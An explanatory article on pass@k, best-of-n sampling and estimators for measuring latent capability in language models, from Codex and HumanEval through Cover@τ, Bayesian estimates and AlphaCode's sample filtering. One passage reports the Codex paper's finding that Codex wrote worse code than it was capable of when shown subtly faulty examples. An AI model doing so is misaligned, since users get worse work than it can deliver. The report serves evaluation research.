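# Best-of-n sampling and pass@k reporting as early evidence of latent capability

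## Sampling many answers and the idea of latent capability

Pass@k is a score for language models that allows k attempts at each problem in a test and counts a problem as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Best-of-n sampling applies the same idea to using a model, by drawing n answers and submitting the one that some selection method ranks highest. Researchers testing models on coding adopted both from 2021 on, and researchers testing them on mathematics followed. They often reported pass@1 alongside pass@k for k as high as 100, and the second figure could be more than twice the first. A gap that large suggests that the model can already do more than its usual answers show. This matters because people test models partly to learn what the models will do later, after further training or for users who try many times.

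### One model, many answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure then turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) counts this procedure among the conditions of a test, not as part of the model. Temperature is a setting of the procedure. At a temperature near zero, almost all the probability falls on the token with the highest score, and the model gives the same answer every time. Higher temperatures spread the probability over more tokens, so the answers vary more.

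A sample is one complete answer drawn in this way. The model, the prompt and the settings together determine the probability of every possible answer. The model's success probability on a problem is the sum of the probabilities of all the correct answers.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports three such numbers. The paper introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule) of 164 hand-written Python exercises. Each exercise describes a function in a few lines and comes with unit tests, which run the function on chosen inputs and check the results. A sample from the largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, passed with probability 0.9 when the task was to add one to every number in a list, 0.17 when it was to sum the odd numbers in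 the even positions of a list, and 0.005, or one sample in 200, when it was to undo a simple scrambling of letters in groups of three.

If the samples are independent, these probabilities fix how often a batch of samples will contain a success:

| Exercise | 1 sample | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Sum odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
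| Unscramble groups of three letters | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

An evaluator who tried each exercise once would most likely report that Codex could do only the first. With 100 samples, Codex is as sure to solve the second as the first, and it may or may not solve the third.

The bottom row of the table shows what a benchmark reports. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, both averaged over the benchmark's problems. Researchers who study how pass@k grows with k also call it coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. Both figures depend on the sampling temperature. For a Codex model of 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more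 varied, which helps pass@100 because a hundred near-copies of one wrong answer are no more useful than a single copy.

Someone or something still has to pick out the correct sample. A verifier is anything that judges whether a sample is correct, such as unit tests, a program that checks proofs, or a second model trained for the purpose. Real verifiers make mistakes, and a wrong answer that a verifier accepts is called a false positive. An oracle is a hypothetical verifier that never makes mistakes, and pass@k is the score best-of-k would reach if an oracle chose the sample. A programmer who wants one suggestion from an autocomplete tool has no oracle and usually no tests. Practical selection methods therefore tend to fall short of pass@k, and this difference is called the selection gap.

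### From resemblance to running the code

This counting requires an easy way to tell correct samples from wrong ones, which researchers had only fairly recently begun to use for code. Before that, they had mostly scored generated programs by their resemblance to a reference solution. Some required an exact match, while others used BLEU, a measure from machine translation that rewards short sequences of words shared with the reference. Resemblance is a poor guide to whether a program works. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the condition "if (b)", which does the same thing as "if (b == true)" when b is a true-or-false value, though the text differs.

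They addressed this by running the programs. They collected 18,356 C++ programs from a competitive programming site, paid crowdworkers to describe each line in plain language, and kept the test cases. Their system proposed up to 100 translations of each line and searched for a combination that compiled and passed the public tests. It then submitted one program, which also had to pass hidden tests. They measured "success rate at B", the share of programs that the system got right within B trials. With 100 trials, the rate rose to 44.7%, from about 25% for the most likely translation alone. Kulal and colleagues also calculated that even an unlimited search could have solved only 55.2% of the problems that were not in the training data, because the rest had at least one line with no correct candidate. Their paper thus already distinguished between whether a model's candidates included a correct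 solution and whether the search found it.

Chen and colleagues credited pass@k to the SPoC work, but the match is loose. The SPoC system tried candidates in order of probability and could adjust its search after a compiler error, whereas pass@k assumes independent draws. The Codex paper also gave new evidence against judging programs by their resemblance to a reference solution. On four randomly chosen HumanEval exercises, the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

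### What "capable" meant in 2020 and 2021

The idea that a model's ordinary answers understate its ability predates Codex. OpenAI had opened GPT-3, the general text model that preceded Codex, to outside testers in mid-2020, and critics soon published lists of questions that it got wrong. Gwern Branwen (2020), a writer who had spent weeks experimenting with the model, replied on Twitter on 17 July: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that when GPT-3 had failed him, he had nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked. A comment under the forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes an extreme case, in which a model may return the same wrong answer every time at temperature zero, even though drawing varied samples and ranking them would almost always produce the right one.

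The remark's claim about absence holds up well, although failures can put an upper limit on the probability of success even if they cannot show that it is zero. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, use the rule of three to set this limit. If 128 samples contain no success, the true probability is below about 3 in 128, or 0.023, with 95% confidence. The limit applies only to the prompt and settings tested, which was Gwern's complaint. The claim about presence is less secure, because a model can succeed by accident.

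A year after the tweet, an appendix to the Codex paper defined the idea. Chen and colleagues call a model capable of a task if it has the "(possibly latent) capacity" to perform it, and they list sufficient conditions for this. One is that people can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, or by "model surgery", a term they don't explain but which suggests direct changes to the model's internals. Another is that the model is capable of a second task that requires the first. They wanted the definition for a test of alignment, in which Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtly faulty code than when it contained sound examples. They argued that, since Codex was capable of the better code, the worse code was a sign of misalignment rather than inability.

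The list omits repeated sampling, although the same paper made pass@k a standard measure. Its final entry, however, allows "some other technique", provided that the technique draws on what is latent in the model and adds nothing new. Sampling seems to qualify easily, because drawing a hundred samples doesn't change the model. But when a verifier such as a set of unit tests picks one program out of a hundred, part of the success is due to the tests, and the model alone still fails 99 times.

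In the sense useful to evaluators, a latent capability is something a model does not do reliably by default but can be brought to do by modest means. Elicitation means bringing out that capability through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or repeated sampling.

### Two readings of one success in a hundred

A model that solves a problem once in 100 samples may have the skill but apply it unreliably, or it may have been lucky. Philosophers have discussed the same puzzle about people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) collects several cases. Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime but lacks the ability to hit it, while a good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to make it. On a simplified version of Romy Jaster's account, having the ability to do something requires succeeding in a high enough proportion of the relevant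 situations in which one intends to do it.

The success probability required to count as capability is a matter of choice. Wang and colleagues consider a model capable of solving a problem if its success probability is at least 0.125, enough to expect one success in eight samples, and incapable if it is below 0.023. By that rule, Codex was capable of the first two exercises in the table and incapable of the unscrambling one. Yet a set of 128 samples would have contained a correct unscrambling function nearly half the time, and classifying problems by a threshold doesn't show what produced such rare successes.

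One success in 100 samples is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18, and a few thousand more samples would narrow that range. But a more precise estimate does not by itself rule out guessing, because a guesser has a steady success rate too. The observed rate has to be compared with the rate that guessing would produce. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model named UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could in principle emit any correct answer, yet they conclude that almost no claim about its abilities is true. When a program passes several tests, this kind of luck is not a plausible explanation, even if the model drew a million samples instead of 100. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe passing all the unit tests by guesswork as nearly impossible.

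Lucky guesses are a bigger concern in mathematics, because graders usually check only the final answer. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model that has narrowed the range by faulty reasoning will sometimes guess the right one. Yue and colleagues read the working for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its samples. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning behind it. On the 2024 AIME, 5 of 6 did, with one unclear case left out. These numbers are small, and one sound derivation does not show that the other correct answers to the same problem were soundly reasoned. Still, they suggest that most of the rare successes examined came from skill rather than luck.

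Another test is to change the problem, which also catches memorised answers. Harding and Sharadin propose that if a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. In the unscrambling exercise, an evaluator might ask for groups of four letters instead of three. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines a capability as a stable pattern across many similar problems, never the outcome of a single sample. The test takes many samples when successes are rare. At a success rate of 1 in 100, an evaluator needs about 300 samples of each variant for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

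The strongest evidence would be a small intervention with a large effect. If a better prompt or a little fine-tuning raises a model's success rate from 1 in 100 to 90 in 100, luck is a poor explanation for the original success. Larger interventions provide weaker evidence, since enough training can teach a model a capability it lacked. The line between drawing out an existing capability and teaching a new one is also not always clear. Wang and colleagues consider a problem with five steps, each of which a model gets right 30% of the time. The model will complete all five about once in 400 samples. If its success rate on each step rises to 70%, it will complete all five one time in six. They call the result a new capability, but one could equally say that the model already had every part of it.

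### The models that came next

That ambiguity began to matter in practice in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering, largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR samples answers from a model, checks them automatically, and trains the model to make answers like the successful ones more probable.

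RLVR starts from a base model, meaning the model before that training, and needs some correct answers to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RLVR learns nothing from a problem on which no sample is correct. If the success probability is 0.005, about one sample in 200 is correct and can be rewarded. Pass@100 had been picking up such problems since 2021, on the same benchmarks where pass@1 made them look unsolved. Did those figures indicate what reasoning models would do, and did anyone read them that way at the time?

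## Codex and the pass@k measure

The way researchers compute pass@100 affects what evaluators could have learned from it about later models, and the obvious shortcut gives the wrong number. Chen and colleagues proposed the method that later papers adopted, and they tried it on Codex with two sets of programming problems.

### Estimating pass@k from a pool of samples

The most direct way to measure pass@100 is to draw 100 samples for each problem and record whether any is correct. The result is right on average but noisy, because each problem scores either 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger pool of n samples, 200 for each HumanEval problem, and counted the c correct ones. They calculated how often k samples picked at random from the pool would include at least one correct one.

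A batch contains no success only if all k of its samples come from the n − c incorrect ones. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) possible batches contain no success. The estimate for one problem is therefore:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all problems. If fewer than k samples are incorrect, every batch of k contains a correct one, so the estimate is 1.

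Suppose that one sample in a pool of 200 is correct and k is 100. A batch then takes up half the pool, so it includes the correct sample half the time, and the estimate is 0.50. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, treats the observed rate of 1 in 200 as the true success probability and gives 1 − 0.995^100, or 0.39. This estimate is lower because, as Chen and colleagues note, the formula in effect puts each sample back in the pool before drawing the next. A hundred such draws reach only about 79 different samples on average, and the repeats cannot add a new success.

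It is less obvious that 0.50 is the better estimate. The Codex exercise on unscrambling letters had a success probability of about 0.005, and for that probability the true pass@100 is 0.39. An evaluator who happened to find exactly one success would therefore do better with the shortcut. But the evaluator doesn't know the true probability, and the number of successes varies from one run to the next:

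| Correct samples out of 200 | How often this happens | Codex estimator | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 6% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Average over many runs | | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Averaged over many runs, the Codex estimator gives the true value, while the shortcut is about 0.07 too low. The shortcut's formula rises steeply at first and then flattens, so lucky runs raise the estimate less than unlucky runs lower it. Finding two successes instead of one raises the estimate by 0.24, while finding none instead of one lowers it by 0.39.

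The Codex estimator is right on average for any success probability p and any pool of at least k samples. Because the samples are interchangeable, every batch of k samples from the pool has the same probability, (1 − p)^k, of containing no successes. The estimator is the share of all possible batches that contain at least one success, so its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the definition of pass@k for one problem. Chen and colleagues reach the same result by algebra. The chance of finding i successes is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i), and C(n, i) × C(n − i, k) / C(n, k) simplifies to C(n − k, i). The sum over i then reduces to (1 − p)^k multiplied by a set of binomial probabilities that add up to 1. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) starts from the fact that the samples are interchangeable and also derives the estimator's variance.

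The larger pool also reduces noise. For the unscrambling exercise, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.49 with a single batch of 100 and 0.32 with the pool of 200. Most of that reduction comes from having twice as many samples. The reduction is larger for smaller values of k, because a pool of 200 then contains many more separate batches.

The shortcut's error matters most when researchers compare models. Chen and colleagues found that the error shrank as n grew but persisted even when n was more than five times k, so a laboratory that drew more samples would seem to have a better model. Later papers have not always understood the problem. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, rejects the shortcut for having too much variance, though in Chen and colleagues' comparison the correct estimator had slightly more variance in small pools of samples. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026),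 a paper on coding agents, criticises a worse mistake: counting the test cases run on a single program as if they were n separate attempts. The derivation holds only if the n samples are independent draws from the same model on the same problem.

### Equal pass@1, different pass@k

The true success probability on a single problem determines its pass@k for every k, but the average success probability across a benchmark does not determine the benchmark's pass@k. For example, one model might always solve the same 10% of problems and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem 10% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 10%. The first still has a pass@100 of 10%, because more samples only repeat its successes and failures. The second has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%.

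The largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval. If it had solved every exercise with that probability, its pass@10 would have been about 97%. If it had always solved some exercises and never solved the rest, its pass@10 would have stayed at 28.8%. Real models fall between these extremes, and the measured pass@10 was 46.8%. Most of the failures must therefore have come from exercises on which the model nearly always failed.

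Applying the shortcut to a benchmark's average pass@1 thus gives an estimate that is too high, often by a wide margin, while applying it to each problem separately gives one that is somewhat too low. Neither method can replace counting successes on each problem, and a published pass@1 is not enough to calculate pass@100.

### Codex on HumanEval

Chen and colleagues trained Codex models of many sizes and tested them on HumanEval, whose exercises have 7.7 unit tests each on average. They also tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available models whose training data was about 8% code:

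| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 12 million | 2.0% | 3.6% | 8.6% |
| Codex | 300 million | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex | 679 million | 16.2% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Codex | 12 billion | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 11.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |

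The paper's abstract gives the largest model's solve rate with 100 samples per exercise as 70.2%, slightly below the 72.3% in the results table. By either figure, the model could write a working function for more than two thirds of the exercises, even though it failed on more than two thirds when sampled only once.

With 100 samples, the 300-million-parameter model solved more exercises (36.3%) than the 12-billion-parameter model did with one (28.8%). The larger model has 40 times as many parameters, so if compute per sample is proportional to parameter count, 100 samples from the small model take about two and a half times as much compute as one from the large model. Repeated sampling could therefore reveal performance in a small model that otherwise appeared only in a much larger one, as long as there was a way to identify the correct samples.

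GPT models similar in size to Codex but without its extra training on code scored near zero at both k = 1 and k = 100, so drawing more samples revealed almost no ability. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens, drawn from 159 gigabytes of Python files, produced Codex. With this much added training, the ability may not have been latent in the GPT models at all. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a trained GPT model gave no better final result than starting from scratch, though training converged faster. That suggests Codex learned most of its programming from the new data, in which case the near-zero pass@100 accurately described the earlier models.

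Because the best temperature is higher for pass@100 than for pass@1, Chen and colleagues recommend choosing it separately for each k. As a result, pass@1 and pass@100 for the same model often come from different sets of samples, and the ratio between them reflects both the extra attempts and the change in temperature. An evaluator who calculates both figures from one pool of high-temperature samples will report a pass@1 below the model's best.

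Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on correct, self-contained functions from programming contests and open-source projects and called the result Codex-S. To screen the training problems, they drew 100 samples for each from the 12-billion-parameter Codex and discarded any problem that no sample solved, judging it either ambiguous or too hard. The largest Codex-S model reached a pass@1 of 37.7% and a pass@100 of 77.5%, though its pass@1 was 32.2% at temperature 0.8. Averaged across model sizes, fine-tuning raised pass@1 by 6.5 percentage points and pass@100 by 15.1, so besides making existing successes more frequent, it enabled the models to solve more exercises within 100 samples.

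### Choosing one program to submit

The 77.5% figure assumes an oracle, for which Chen and colleagues used HumanEval's unit tests. They wanted to know how much of that 77.5% they could keep without the tests, which an autocomplete tool would not have.

Their best method used the probabilities that the model had already calculated for each token. They averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over each sample and submitted the sample with the highest average. With 100 samples from Codex-S, this solved 44.5% of the exercises. Adding up the logarithms instead could do slightly worse than picking a sample at random. A sum favours short programs, because every additional token lowers it.

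They also tried a second model, Codex-D, which they had trained to write descriptions of code. They chose the program from which Codex-D would be most likely to reproduce the original description of the exercise. This "back-translation" did better than a random choice but worse than choosing by average log-probability, and its advantage over random choice faded quickly as the number of samples grew.

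Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability raised Codex-S's score from 37.7% to 44.5%, while an oracle would have reached 77.5%. The method recovered 6.8 of a possible 39.8 points, or about 17%. This slightly understates its benefit, because the 100 samples were drawn at temperature 0.8, where a random sample is correct 32.2% of the time. Measured from that baseline, the method recovered about 27% of the possible gain. On either measure, a user choosing this way would still miss most of the exercises that Codex-S could solve only with repeated sampling.

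Chen and colleagues did much better on APPS, a benchmark of 5,000 test problems from coding websites, rated as introductory, interview or competition level. Each problem's description includes three example inputs with their correct outputs. The researchers drew 1,000 samples from Codex for each problem and kept the ones that passed those examples. A sample from this filtered set then had to pass the problem's full set of tests.

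| APPS level | pass@1 | pass@100 | pass@1000 | pass@1 after filtering | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.1% | 20.2% | 25.0% | 22.8% | 89% |
| Interview | 0.14% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 94% |

The last column compares the gain from filtering with the gain an oracle would have made from the same 1,000 samples. On introductory problems, for example, filtering gained 18.6 of a possible 20.9 points. A single filtered program was also more likely to be correct than a batch of 100 unfiltered programs was to contain a correct one.

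The 17% and the 89% come from different benchmarks with different numbers of samples, so the two methods were not tested under the same conditions. APPS problems also include examples that a program can be run on, while the autocomplete setting was meant to represent users who have none. Even so, the comparison indicates that a few real tests are far more useful for choosing among samples than the model's own probabilities. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the benchmarks' tests accept some wrong programs.

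The competition row shows the largest difference between one attempt and many. Codex solved about 1 in 5,000 of these problems per attempt, and about 1 in 31 with 1,000 attempts. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, so a lower temperature might have raised pass@1. Many programs gave the right outputs but ran too slowly. Counting programs as correct if they passed every test they finished would raise pass@1000 for competition problems from 3.2% to 5.9%.

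### Guesses that count as successes

When k is large, pass@k measures guessing as well as skill, especially where graders check only a short final answer. A program that ignored the problems and picked at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@100 of about 10%, and a pass@1,024 of about 64%.

Smaller sets of possible answers make this worse. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 distinct values in the test set. The model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples per problem. Random guessing among 30 values would reach 97% with 100 samples.

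Language models rarely guess so blindly. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often models guess. The researchers cut off a model's working at various points and had the model finish it 128 times from each one. The proportion of correct endings should rise along the way if the reasoning is leading to the answer. If that proportion stays near zero until just before the answer, the model has probably guessed. On the 2024 AIME, this late jump appeared in 20% of the correct answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 14% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model of the same family. It appeared in none of those from a newer 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Leaving out the suspected guesses substantially lowered the two smaller models' pass@k on the 2025 AIME.

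These results fit Yue and colleagues' finding that most of the rare AIME successes they read included at least one answer with sound reasoning. Guessing inflates pass@k, mainly for weak models and large values of k, but it does not account for most successes at the values of k the Codex paper used. It hardly affects HumanEval, where a program must pass several unit tests.

One proposed fix is to check the reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduced CoT-Pass@k, which uses the Codex estimator but counts a sample as correct only if a second language model, the judge, also accepts its chain of thought. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving the final answer alone. Three judges accepted 93%,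 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. Two of the judges mostly rejected solutions only when the final answer was wrong, and the third, which is the one CoT-Pass@k specifies, accepted most wrong answers as well. One wrong number is a small flaw, but a judge that misses deleted steps cannot reliably distinguish reasoning from guessing.

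### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues proposed a simpler fix in October 2025. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. At τ = 0.2, for instance, a problem counts only if at least one sample in five is correct. Random guessing among 30 possible answers succeeds about 3% of the time, so a problem solved that way doesn't count.

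Cover@τ distinguishes the two imaginary models with a pass@1 of 10%. For the model that always solves the same tenth of the problems, it is 10% at every threshold. For the model that solves each problem one time in ten, it is 100% up to τ = 0.1 and zero above that. The area under the Cover@τ curve from τ = 0 to 1 equals pass@1, so it is the same for both models, even though their curves have very different shapes.

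Dragoi and colleagues also proved that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at each threshold τ. At k = 1, all thresholds count equally. As k grows, the weight shifts towards lower thresholds, and at k = 100 half of it falls on thresholds below 0.7%. Pass@100 therefore mostly measures how many problems a model can solve at least occasionally, and it changes little if the model becomes more reliable on problems it already solves often.

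The choice of threshold τ can change which model looks better. On one set of probability problems that differed from the training problems, Dragoi and colleagues found that a model without RLVR overtook the RLVR-trained versions with enough samples. Its advantage held for τ below 0.01 and had largely gone by τ = 0.025. Averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem, the model without RLVR solved 14.9% of problems at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. After one form of RLVR, the figures were 33.6% and 23.3%.

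A high threshold, though, excludes much of the latent capability an evaluator is looking for. Cover@0.2 counts the unscrambling exercise as a failure, although Codex's rare successes on it were not guesses. A threshold just above the success rate of blind guessing would keep more of the rare successes while still excluding blind guesses. But estimating such small probabilities takes many samples, and a model could still exceed the threshold by narrowing the possible answers through faulty reasoning and then guessing among them.

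### Bayesian estimates and small samples

Other researchers have tried to learn more from fewer samples with Bayesian statistics, which combine the observed results with an assumption, called a prior, about which success probabilities are likely. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) assume that all probabilities are equally likely beforehand. After c successes in n samples, their estimate for a problem is (c + 1)/(n + 2). They average this over the benchmark, report an uncertainty range, and advise against ranking one model above another if their ranges overlap.

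Their method, which Hariri and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, ranks models exactly as their average accuracy would. It needed an average of 44 samples per problem to reach a stable ranking of 11 models on one mathematics contest and 27 on another, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49. But they treated the ranking by average accuracy over 80 samples as correct, so the experiment shows only that pass@k is an inefficient way to find the model with the best pass@1. Pass@k may still be a good measure of what a model can do in many attempts, and ranking models by that ability may well give a different order.

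Their prior would also be bad for estimating pass@100. It treats all success probabilities as equally likely, so after a model fails a problem 200 times in a row, the expected pass@100 is still 33%. This estimate would be far too high for a benchmark full of problems that the model never solves.

The Codex estimator is undefined with fewer than k samples per problem, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Two papers from 2026 avoid this by learning a prior from the benchmark itself: *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, by Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, by Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita. Both methods use the spread of successes across all the problems to fit a curve to the underlying probabilities, then calculate from the curve what a larger number of samples would give.

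Tironi and colleagues tested this on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks with 80 samples per problem. They used 10 of the 80 to predict the average of pass@1 through pass@60. The shortcut formula was off by 5.1 percentage points on average, and their method by 2.9. When there are at least k samples, they recommend the Codex estimator.

Predictions of this kind depend most on the problems with no successes. If a model has failed a problem ten times, its success probability could be zero or 1 in 100, and ten samples are too few to distinguish the two. Verine and colleagues allow for a separate group of problems that the model never solves, which they found especially informative on a benchmark where many success probabilities were close to zero. Asking how large that group is, and whether it is really out of reach, is much the same as asking how much latent capability the model has. An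 estimate based on the shape of a fitted curve is weak evidence on that question, and more samples on the unsolved problems would be better evidence.

### How code papers took up the measure

In the two and a half years after Codex, it became common for developers to report pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 on HumanEval when presenting a new code model. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (Zheng, Ning and colleagues, 2024) collects published scores for well over a hundred models and versions, and most entries include all three. Some developers, including Google for its PaLM models and Meta for the first LLaMA models, left out pass@10 but kept pass@100. By the time of the survey, the best pass@100 had reached 95.4%, which left little room for improvement.

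The habit was already weakening by then. The 13 entries with the highest pass@1 in Zheng and colleagues' table, among them GPT-4 and several systems built on it, have no figure for pass@10 or pass@100. Once a model solves most of a benchmark at the first attempt, extra samples can add little. Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024) likewise observed in *PythonSaga* that only pass@1 was reported for most code models. On their own, harder set of 185 problems, GPT-4's score still rose from 12.4% at pass@1 to 33.1% at pass@10.

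Yadav and colleagues also noticed that papers differed widely in the number of samples used for each score. The developers of StarCoder, an open code model, drew 200 samples per problem from open models but 20 from models available only through a paid service. Yadav and colleagues used 20 for every model. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) drew 8 samples to estimate pass@1, pass@2 and pass@4, and *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of very hard mathematics, drew 100.

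With the Codex estimator, the size of the sample pool does not raise or lower the score on average, but a smaller pool makes the score noisier and limits how large k can be. Different temperatures and prompts can shift the score itself. Zheng and colleagues found two papers that reported pass@100 scores of 55.2% and 50.8% for the same 16-billion-parameter model, and two others that reported pass@1 scores of 8.9% and 11.1% for the same smaller model. A gap of a few points between models from different papers therefore means little unless the settings match.

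Current papers on reasoning usually draw several samples per problem and report their average accuracy, called avg@N or simply pass@1, mainly because single-run scores are noisy. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, uses three attempts for its main results, and *SHAPE* (2026) uses 32 for each AIME problem. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of one family of training methods, notes that a single question is worth more than three percentage points on a 30-question AIME and that two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points. It recommends reporting an average with a range of uncertainty, along with pass@k to reveal any loss of variety in a model's answers.

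Some papers report both average accuracy and pass@k. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives the average over 16 samples as its main result and adds pass@16 as a check. One of its starting models averaged 51.9% on the 2024 AIME and had a pass@16 of 83.3%. Evaluators of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also use a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), which tests agents on questions about medical records, a model with 235 billion parameters solved 20.5% of the questions at least once in four attempts, but only 5.2% in all four.

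The shift to reporting averages did not make repeated sampling less common. Researchers who draw 32 samples per problem to get a more stable pass@1 estimate can also calculate pass@32 from the same samples, even if they publish only the average.

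## AlphaCode: a million samples and ten submissions

The Codex paper used at most 1,000 samples per problem. Within a year DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, was drawing up to a million. It announced AlphaCode, its system for programming contests, on 2 February 2022 in *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system worked. Because someone in a contest has to choose which programs to submit, the researchers could measure both how often the samples included a correct program and in how many of those cases a practical method could find one.

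### Counting submissions as well as samples

Li and colleagues took their test problems from Codeforces, a website that holds weekly contests. Competitors typically have about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem has a long description and at least one example input with its correct output. The site runs every submitted program on hidden tests, tells the competitor whether it passed them all, and penalises failed submissions. Pass@k is a poor model of these contests because it assumes a contestant can submit all k programs without penalty.

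Li and colleagues therefore defined n@k, the share of problems solved when the system draws k samples and may submit at most n of them. Most of their results use 10@k. The system may use any information a competitor would have to choose its ten programs, including the example tests but not the hidden ones. Pass@k is the special case k@k, in which the system submits every sample. To reduce noise, they drew a pool larger than k and averaged over many random subsets of it, much as the Codex estimator does.

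If the system chose its ten submissions at random, 10@k would equal pass@10 for every k, because ten random programs from a pool of a million are no more likely to include a correct one than the first ten drawn. Any rise in 10@k with k therefore comes from the selection method's use of the larger pool.

### From a million programs to ten

AlphaCode's models, with 300 million to 41 billion parameters, trained first on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on solutions to about 13,000 contest problems. All the training data was public by 14 July 2021, and all the validation and test problems appeared later.

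For each new problem, AlphaCode generated half its programs in Python and half in C++. Each prompt also included random topic tags, such as "greedy" or "number theory", and a random difficulty rating. During training, these labels had described the actual problem, but competitors don't see them until a contest is over. Random labels steer the model towards different approaches, and a relatively high temperature also adds variety. With a model of about 1 billion parameters and 1,024 samples per problem, new random tags for every sample gave a 10@k of 13.5%. The problem's true tags gave 13.3%, and one random set of tags reused for all of a problem's samples gave 11.9%.

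The system then ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, which removed more than 99% of them. On average, 0.73% of the 41-billion-parameter model's programs passed, or about 7,300 out of a million, though the number varied widely between problems. On 8% of the validation problems, none of the million passed.

Thousands of surviving programs are still too many for ten submissions, and many of them do the same thing with different code. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to write new test inputs from a problem's description. The system ran up to 8,192 surviving programs on 50 of these inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, and even an invalid input can help separate programs that behave differently. The system submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest,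 until it had used its ten submissions.

An invented example shows how much each step can contribute. Suppose that 10,000 of a million programs pass the example tests, and that 200 of those are correct. Ten programs picked at random from the full million would include a correct one about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 18% for ten picked from the 10,000. If all the correct programs behave alike, and at most nine wrong behaviours are more common, submitting one program from each of the ten largest clusters will include a correct one.

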